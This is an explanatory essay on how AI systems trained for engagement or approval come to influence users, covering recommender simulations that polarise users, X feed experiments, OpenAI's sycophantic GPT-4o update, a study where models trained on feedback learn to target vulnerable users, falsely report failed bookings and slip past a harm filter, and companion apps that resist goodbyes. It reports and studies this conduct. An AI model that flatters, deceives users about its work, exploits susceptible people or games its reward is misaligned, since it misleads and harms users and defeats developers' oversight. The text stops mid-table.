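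In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A program that counts only the present reward should never cooperate, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation became common in large populations. Learners that happened to cooperate had better scores when the copying took place, so cooperation spread even though no single learner took future rewards into account.

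A company that tests several versions of a feed and keeps the one with the best monthly figures seems to be in a similar position, even if each version is optimized only for the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each available action, with the discount factor at zero and no outer selection. In three of five runs, the program still cooperated 80–90% of the time. Its previous move tended to match its current one, so cooperation coincided with good rewards, which raised the program's estimate of cooperation's value.

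They then simulated a news service. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training improved the system's predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, the service typically had only one type of reader left. These additional changes appeared only in systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, which suggests that less accurate systems could not learn to act on the incentive.

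This simulation also separates two effects that look alike in a company's figures. A service can get better at predicting its readers by changing what they like or by driving away the ones it predicts badly. Both change the average reader, but only the first changes what individual readers like.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of the environment so that none of them benefits from changes it made earlier. It worked in the small tests but didn't work well in the news simulation.

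### A simulated feed that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that learned over a long horizon, to see what strategy it would find. It made 30 recommendations in a row to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user had a probability of clicking on each source. A "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the others. They also assumed, in line with some studies of social media, that an article from the opposing side strengthens a partisan user's preference for her own side.

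The learner's strategy for left-wing users had three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it recommended centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it recommended mostly right-wing articles, though the user seldom clicked on them. In the second half, it recommended left-wing articles to the user, who was now more partisan and clicked more often. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with the sides reversed. It did not do this to the centrist user, whose opinions it could not change. The same pattern appeared with strongly partisan users who were not included in its training.

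Chollet imagined a network that would push people towards a chosen opinion by showing a user's post only to people who disagreed with it. In this simulation, no one had set a target opinion, and the learner pushed users whichever way they already leaned.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their small simulation, so the result shows that ordinary training can learn to exploit such an effect if users respond in this way. A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for a third of the session and then stuck with whatever had done best, earned similar rewards. A designer could therefore have avoided the polarising strategy with little loss of reward, but training produced it each time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the experiment.

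### Penalties for changing tastes

Another remedy is to penalize the system in training for the changes it causes. In the worked example, suppose the penalty is 0.2 clicks for every period after the third in which the user's tastes differ from her old ones. The new tastes then yield a net 0.7 clicks per period instead of 0.9, and changing her tastes raises the system's total only if the horizon exceeds nine periods. A penalty of 0.3 removes the gain at any horizon.

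Carroll and colleagues tried this in their 2022 simulation. Preferences can't be observed directly, so they trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, and used it to predict how tastes would develop under a new feed. They scored each feed by the tastes users had at the time, the tastes they had started with, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The penalised systems had to do well on all three measures.

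| Feed | Judged by current tastes | Judged by starting tastes | Judged by tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon feed without a penalty did best by the usual measure, but its users ended up choosing items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The short-horizon feed also changed users' tastes a lot, which is a further reason not to rely on short horizons alone.

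The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is nearly 30%, and few companies would accept it unless they were made to. The researchers had also set up the simulation so that changing users would increase engagement, which may not be true of every real feed.

The learned model ranked the systems correctly but overrated the worst one, which matters for anyone who wants to audit a feed this way. It estimated a combined score of 8.91 for the long-horizon feed without a penalty, whose true score was 6.33.

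### Objectives that leave the user out

A penalty for changing users' preferences gives the system an incentive to keep those preferences the same. Krueger and colleagues pointed out that removing the incentive to change preferences is different, and often better, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a method for removing the incentive to change users. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what a good outcome for that part would be and easy to do harm by deliberately interfering with it, as with a person's political beliefs. The method scores each possible action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would under some default action, so the system gets no credit for anything it gains by changing that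 part.

In the worked example, suppose the default is to serve the user's current tastes, which leaves them unchanged. The plan to change her tastes scores 0.4 for three periods and at most 0.6 afterwards, because the calculation ignores her new tastes. However long the horizon, the plan never does better than the default.

The system may still change her by accident, so the method is safe only if the delicate part is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and are exposed to many competing influences, but say proving stability is an open problem. The calculation also needs a causal model of how users respond,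 because experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single step.

### Legitimate change, compared with what?

All these remedies except the short horizon need a baseline, meaning a description of how the user would have developed without improper influence, and nobody has a good one.

Her starting tastes are the simplest choice, but a feed that held her to them would be poor. Kasirzadeh and Evans mention a user who becomes interested in politics on her own, but whose feed keeps showing her little of it because it relies on an outdated picture of her. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out in their 2023 paper on manipulation that a news feed changes its readers by informing them, and that it should.

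The 2022 simulation used random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. The ideal comparison would be a user who could see and digest everything on offer and choose for herself, but no such user exists to supply data. Random recommendations at least remove the system's control over what users see, but they also change people. In the simulation, users with a random feed drifted in the opposite direction from users with trained feeds. On a real platform, a month of random posts would leave hardly anyone the same as if they had stayed off it.

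Farquhar and colleagues leave the choice of default action to the designer, who still has to solve the problem. If the default is last year's feed, the method treats whatever that feed did to people as natural.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) explains why better data won't settle this. The standard model uses one reward function to value every event. The paper instead uses a separate reward function for each set of preferences a person might have, so the same person can value the same event differently as her preferences change. In the worked example, the changed user is happy with items that earn 0.9 clicks a period, but her earlier self might have found them worthless. Choosing a baseline means deciding which self's judgment to accept. The paper also argues that when preferences can change, existing methods for aligning AI with them can systematically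 reward questionable influence, a problem that also affects chatbots trained on users' ratings.

### Switching X's feed on and off

A field experiment has a simpler baseline, because it compares one real feed with another. In the summer of 2023, several months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the platform (by then renamed X) let users choose between an algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this setting to run an experiment without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

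They recruited people in the United States who used X at least several times a month, assigned each at random to the chronological or the algorithmic feed, and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 had used the algorithmic one, which was the default. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had used the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the rest.

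| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Gave priority to issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Did not have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

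The figures are differences in percentage points from people who stayed on their old feed. All the differences for switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none for switching it off are. A combined index of political attitudes moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction when people switched the algorithm on, and 0.02 (indistinguishable from zero) when they switched it off. The group that switched it off was three times as large, so a lack of data doesn't explain the second result. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

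A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants saw on each feed. Posts on the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those on the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed was also about 20% more likely to show conservative posts and 3% more likely to show liberal posts. It was 27% more likely to show posts from political activists and 58% less likely to show posts from news organisations. The effect on opinions seemed to come from Republicans and independents, although Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to test this reliably.

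The experiment doesn't show directly whether the effects last after someone switches the algorithm off, because nobody went from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back during the study. Gauthier and colleagues infer that they do last because long-standing users of the algorithm held the same views after seven weeks without it, and because people who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would reach them on either feed. The researchers worked out what these people's chronological feeds would now contain, and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts than on the feeds of people who had never switched.

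In the formal model's terms, the user's state turned out to include the list of accounts she follows. The algorithm can change this list by showing her people she decides to follow, and the list stays changed after the algorithm is removed.

Differences between the two groups of users could instead explain the lopsided result. The minority who had gone out of their way to choose the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news. The result held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to resemble each other, but they acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they could not measure, such as a desire for control. People who want control might react more strongly to an algorithm than those who had never minded it. An experiment that randomly assigned new users a feed from their first day would help to separate the two explanations.

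### Why other experiments came out differently

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary of the study, these users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Companion studies on Meta's platforms found no effects on attitudes either. Many people took these results to mean that feed algorithms matter less to politics than critics had feared.

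The X experiment suggests a narrower reading of the Meta study. That study switched the algorithm off for people who were used to it, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they did the same on X. If an algorithm affects people by leading them to new accounts, switching it off later would not undo that. This explanation is plausible but untested on Facebook, where nobody has published an experiment that switches the algorithm on for people who were not using it. The platforms and years also differ, and people may hold firmer views in the last weeks of a presidential campaign than in the summer of an off year.

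Experiments that take people off a platform altogether fit this explanation fairly well. People who leave stop seeing both the accounts they follow and the algorithm's suggestions. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In 2020 it seemed to reduce support for Trump, though that effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of a study that appeared in *Science* in 2025, reports an experiment that left X's algorithm on and changed only how much participants saw of one kind of political post. A browser extension intercepted each participant's "For you" feed, and a language model scored the political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices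 and opposition to working across party lines. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes made up about 11% of the average feed. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group, which cut exposure by 91%, and added more of them for another, which raised exposure by 23%. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants, and the feeds were left unchanged for the first three days.

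Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate changes of this size with about three years of change in American attitudes at the recent pace. The effects are small and their size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in warmth is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts were also less angry and sad while reading, by four or five points out of 100, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

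One study on X found that a feed can change how people feel about the other party, and another found that it didn't, but the two studies tested different changes. Piccardi and colleagues removed almost all of the posts most likely to cause hostility. The switch that Gauthier and colleagues studied altered many things at once and raised the share of conservative posts by only about three percentage points.

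Another difference is that Gauthier and colleagues found their effects in opinions about current issues, which the Piccardi study didn't measure. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such opinions shift more easily than party identity, which might take far longer than seven weeks to change.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Opinions on issues | Feelings about the other party |
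|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Algorithm off | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Algorithm off | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Algorithm on | More conservative | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | Fewer hostile posts | Not measured | Warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | More hostile posts | Not measured | Colder |

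Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted, although people who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, against 0.74% in the control group. They take the result as a sign that platforms could show less hostility without losing much engagement. That may be too hopeful, because a company would want a larger study before dismissing a gap of that size as noise.

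### What users could have noticed

Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X. About 74% said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. The 74% figure includes the control groups, whose feeds the extension had not reordered, so it isn't strong evidence that people fail to notice reordering. Still, the participants had installed research software on their own browsers, which gave them more reason to look for changes than ordinary users have.

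Participants in the other X experiment knew which feed they were on, because the researchers had told them to use it, but they would have struggled to see its political slant. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a user whose own feeds matched these averages would have to read and classify about 3,300 posts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 94 posts a day, the median in the Piccardi study, that would take five weeks on each feed. The loss of news was much easier to detect. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic one, and about 100 posts from each would have been enough to show the difference.

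The effect on her own opinions was even harder to notice. For about every 18 people who had the algorithm switched on, one more came to think the Trump investigations were unacceptable. Nothing in that person's experience would distinguish her from people who would have thought so anyway, and she could probably give reasons for her view. The feed's effect showed up only in the comparison between randomly chosen groups.

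The list of accounts she follows is a better place to look because it is a record. She can go through it and ask how she came across each account and whether she would have looked for it herself. Switching to the chronological feed is a weaker check than it seems, since that feed shows her posts from accounts the algorithm may have led her to follow. X also runs that feed, so it is not fully an outside channel.

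### Why a change of opinion is not proof of manipulation

Newspapers, teachers and friends change people's opinions too. Some of the conservative posts that X promoted may have contained good arguments, and anyone convinced by those arguments was persuaded in the ordinary way. The experiment recorded each post's political leaning and the kind of account it came from, but not whether the post gave readers reasons.

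The baseline is also a problem. Gauthier and colleagues compared the algorithmic feed with the chronological one, which has its own biases. It favours accounts that post often, and it contained far more posts from news organisations. A critic could say instead that the chronological feed had kept people more liberal than they would otherwise have been. The experiment shows that the choice of feed affects people's opinions, but it can't show which of the two sets of opinions is distorted.

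The experiment also doesn't show why the algorithm ranked posts as it did. The algorithm may have promoted posts that attract likes, with the change in opinions as a side effect that played no part in training. It may have learned that some changes in users bring more clicks later, as the simulated feeds did. Or someone at the company may have wanted the slant. All three would produce much the same survey results. If the first explanation is right, opinions on current issues shifted within weeks without any incentive to shift them, which bears on the assumption that Farquhar and colleagues had to make.

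Philosophical accounts of manipulation disagree about this case. On the hidden-influence account, it matters that users knew an algorithm chose their posts but had no practical way to tell which way it leaned. Someone would still have to show that the influence was intended and exploited a weakness. Klenk's account would probably count a feed that selects posts for engagement as manipulative even if it changes nobody's opinion. If so, the null results from Meta would not show that Facebook's feed wasn't manipulative.

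The reranking experiment challenges the view that only bad effects count as manipulation. It made people feel warmer towards their opponents by moving posts out of sight, without giving them a reason to feel that way. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, but a platform that did the same to all its users without telling them would be influencing them covertly, even though many of them might welcome the purpose.

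The test that Kasirzadeh and Evans proposed would come closer than any survey to showing whether X's ranking system exploits its effect on users' opinions. X could train the system a second time on simulated users whose opinions never respond to what they read, then compare the two sets of rankings. Any differences would show where the system was exploiting that effect, while identical rankings would mean that it wasn't, even if the effect existed. Outsiders can't run this test because the training process and the data belong to X.

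## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: what training on user approval teaches

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The company expected users to find the change fairly subtle, but the new version flattered them, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI started withdrawing the new version on April 28.

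Unlike a feed, a chatbot writes its own words and can tailor them to a single reader. The evidence about the cause is also better than it was for X's feed, because OpenAI published two accounts of what it had changed.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first trains a chatbot on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The criteria include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

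The second and longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

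OpenAI has not published the weights it gave these signals, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the total rewards are:

candid answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.8 − 0.2w

flattering answer: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

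The candid answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.5. Suppose w starts at 0.40 and two changes each add 0.06. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.708 to 0.684. Both together raise w to 0.52, and the flattering answer then scores higher, by 0.708 to 0.696, so testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

### What the tests showed

OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. Results generally looked good on its standard evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the evaluations it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

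Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to go by the users' reactions instead of the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The users' reactions were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both in training and in the A/B test. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers have improved.

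OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned before release that the new version was too sycophantic. It also reports that this version, known internally as HH, did well in A/B tests because people came back to it more often.

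### How it came to light

Users made the problem public within days. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) linked to a Reddit post by a user whose absurd business idea ChatGPT had called genius. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

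The flattery was easy to expose because it was crude and reached everyone, including people who were joking or testing the model. Those people knew their ideas were bad and could compare answers on a forum that OpenAI did not control.

Milder sycophancy was harder to notice. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails in March, before the update, from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. The version OpenAI restored in April dated from March and was also sycophantic. According to The Decoder, the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. It is unclear from these cases how much the chatbot contributed, but they were not confined to the few days of the April update.

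### How ratings reward flattery and omission

Training on ratings works best when the rater can judge the answer independently. This is harder when the rater is also the person the answer influences:

1. A user asks a question, and the model answers it.
2. The answer changes what she believes about the subject, about herself or about how well the model has helped her.
3. She rates the answer in light of those new beliefs.
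4. Training makes answers with good ratings more likely, however they earned them.

Praise can sway users' ratings more easily than those of paid annotators. An annotator rating an answer about someone else's novel isn't flattered by praise for it, but the novelist may take the same praise as a sign of good judgment. The model can also learn a good deal about a user from her messages, while it usually knows nothing about the annotator.

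Omission wins approval because users can't mark an answer down for leaving out something they don't know about. Suppose an assistant tries to buy theatre tickets and the purchase fails, but the user can't see the error. If the assistant reports the error, she is disappointed and may give a thumbs-down. If it says the tickets are booked, she gives a thumbs-up, and that rating is already in the training data when she finds out she has no tickets.

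A short planning horizon, one of the remedies for recommender systems, gives little protection here, because the influence and the reward can both come within a single answer.

### The susceptible two per cent

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published five months before the ChatGPT update, showed in simulation how manipulative a model can become when it is trained on user feedback. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety, and used other language models to play the users. The simulated users rated the model's messages from 1 to 10. In each round, the best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and the model trained on both.

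The researchers set up four kinds of conversation, in which simulated users described a bad habit or impulse to a chatbot therapist, asked for a booking that the software could not complete, asked whether to try something risky, or raised a political question. At first, all the users rewarded harmful answers in at least some circumstances. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and theft, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, playing down risks and agreeing with extreme political views. When a pharmacist wanted to sell medication from work to pay for lottery tickets, the model called this "more like a temporary loan".

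Most real people would not reward a therapist for such advice. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into a "gameable" group, who gave good ratings when the model approved of their harmful plans, and everyone else, who didn't. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and give harmful advice almost only to them. This strategy earned the highest ratings because each group got the kind of answer it rewarded.

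In these experiments, background notes described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The researchers tried other cues in an evenly divided population:

- When the only difference in the notes was a favourite colour, the model learned to mislead people who liked red and treat those who liked blue properly.
- When both groups began with identical messages, the model used the rest of the conversation to tell them apart. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

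A developer who looks only at averages could easily miss this. A random sample of 100 of these therapy conversations has a 13% chance of containing no gameable user. If therapy conversations made up 1% of a chatbot's traffic, a reviewer would need to read about 15,000 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95% chance of finding a harmful one.

Standard benchmarks did no better. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, scores often barely changed even when the model had trained only on gameable users, and the differences disappeared when 2% of users were gameable. The questions did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour, so asking more of them would not have helped. A more promising test is to send the same message with different user profiles and compare the answers, but the tester has to guess which details matter, and few would think to vary the user's favourite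 colour.

The results show what training can produce, but they don't measure how often it happens in real products. The simulated users were simpler than people, the booking software always failed, and users who took the risky action were always glad they had. The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but those models are also far weaker than current chatbots.

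### Filters and model judges

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy conversations, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores might have thought the problem was getting better.

The other was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions of this judge, including one with written principles and one that graded harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

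In the booking conversations, for example, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded once the filter was in place. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The failed purchase was visible to the judge, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception, but it still let many of these conversations through. This steering is also harder for users to detect, because they will eventually discover a missing ticket but may never question their decision to stay home.

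In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that remained.

The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answers, and the instructions for this test were extreme. Still, the result suggests that a model's stated good intentions are poor evidence of how it treats people.

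### Evidence from conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for related problems among real users by analysing 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Claude models classified the conversations so that nobody had to read them. On a test set, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

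The study measured "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that a conversation leads someone to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. Severe potential for false beliefs, which includes the AI confirming a delusion or inventing information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two harms was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that at 100 million conversations a day, the rate for false beliefs would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily.

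The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. False beliefs most often came from Claude agreeing with what the user already thought, and rarely from outright invention. In some of the worst cases, users told stories of surveillance and persecution, Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users built further theories on its replies.

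These users were mostly asking for agreement, so it is hard to say whether the user or the AI was leading. The researchers also could not follow anyone beyond a single conversation. They found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had taken actions they regretted or did not recognise as their own in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably minimums, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

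In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted in ways that did not reflect their values.

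Rated conversations are not a random sample, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid answer. Still, one would expect this pattern if people can give harmful answers low ratings only after they recognise the harm.

The study also tested whether Anthropic's training would reward such answers. The researchers chose 360 prompts to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to select among them. A preference model predicts which answers people would prefer, and this one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers this way did not greatly change how common disempowering replies were. Other training goals can apparently offset much of the influence of raw ratings, which fits OpenAI's explanation that its primary reward signal had been keeping sycophancy in check.

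### Why satisfaction scores can't detect it

A satisfaction score records what a user thinks of an answer after reading it. If the answer has misled her about the subject, it has probably misled her about its own quality too. A low score may reveal an attempt at influence that failed or that she noticed in time, but if the attempt succeeded, her score will look like one for a good answer.

Averaging approval across all users makes this worse. Suppose a new model raises the thumbs-up rate from 50% to 95% among the most susceptible 2% of users and doesn't change it for anyone else. The overall rate would rise by 0.9 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test.

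Measuring satisfaction over a longer period helps only if users eventually discover what happened. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with missing theatre tickets, but it may do nothing for someone who has adopted a conspiracy theory, since most of the Claude users who adopted such beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. Return rates have the same weakness, because people also come back to be flattered.

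A developer needs a measure that doesn't depend on the user's opinion of the answer. The developer can check answers against known facts, compare the answers different people get to the same question, or have someone with no stake in the matter judge the advice.

### What developers have changed, and what tests show in 2026

After the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to run trials with volunteers before some releases and to publish fuller notes on what each update changes. The promise about blocking launches would have mattered most in April, but OpenAI still decides for itself when its testers' doubts are serious enough to stop one.

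Commercial pressure on OpenAI continued. According to The Decoder, OpenAI put stricter safeguards into GPT-5, then brought back a warmer tone in October 2025 because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness. That same month, the head of ChatGPT warned of intense competition, and the company aimed to raise daily use by 5% by the end of the year.

Developers across the industry now also often supplement human ratings with artificial examples based on written principles, though Sharma and colleagues note that human feedback remains central. It is unclear whether ratings are the main source of the problem. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, of three to eight billion parameters, after each stage of training. They used one benchmark for each of three behaviours: giving up a correct answer when the user objects, siding with the user's opinions,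 and protecting the user's self-image when giving advice. The table shows the average score across the three models, where higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Behaviour | After training on raw text | After training on example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
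| Protecting the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training, the stage that teaches a model to favour answers that raters preferred. That stage raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should examine the example answers they choose as well as what users like.

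This doesn't rule out the thumbs-up signal as a cause. The open models learned from prepared pairs of better and worse answers, while OpenAI added ratings from ChatGPT's users. The two findings are compatible, since a model can learn sycophancy from examples and become more sycophantic when its users' approval counts for more. Outsiders can't run the same test on ChatGPT without access to the versions from each stage of its training.

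The table also shows why a single sycophancy score can mislead. During training, the models became less likely to abandon a correct answer but more likely to side with the user's opinion. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the first of these benchmarks, cites evidence that scores change substantially when the user's message is a question instead of an assertion. It also notes that the language models that usually grade these tests have seldom been checked against what people perceive as sycophantic. Since these benchmarks report averages, a low score would not rule out a model that flatters only the people most likely to reward it.

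## Companion apps and people's contact with one another

A companion app is a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant. Apps such as Replika and Character.ai can change how much contact people have with one another, even though they don't filter their users' mail or choose whom they meet. A companion can keep a user talking when she meant to leave, advise her about the people in her life, or become the one she talks to instead of them. Researchers have mostly studied these effects over minutes or weeks, but the worry is that users will become isolated over years.

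### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three collections of chatbot conversations for 60 farewell expressions such as "gtg". These appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those in each of the other two collections. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

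When a user says goodbye, the company learns that they are about to leave while the chatbot can still reply. The researchers tested how six popular apps responded to goodbyes: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation. GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two of them coded the replies.

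The most common manipulative reply suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, described physically holding the user back, or ignored the goodbye. PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish used none. The paper reports an average of 37.4%, which excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%. If people say goodbye to the other five apps about as often as in the three collections, between 4% and 9% of conversations would contain such a reply.

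The audit can't show why the apps reply this way, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers wrote the tactics into the chatbots' instructions or training produced them. Some replies may also be part of a role the chatbot is playing. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai offer large selections of characters, many of them written by users, and a user who chooses a jealous vampire may want possessive replies.

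To measure the effect on users, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a single exchange from an invented app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

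| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time spent in the chat afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
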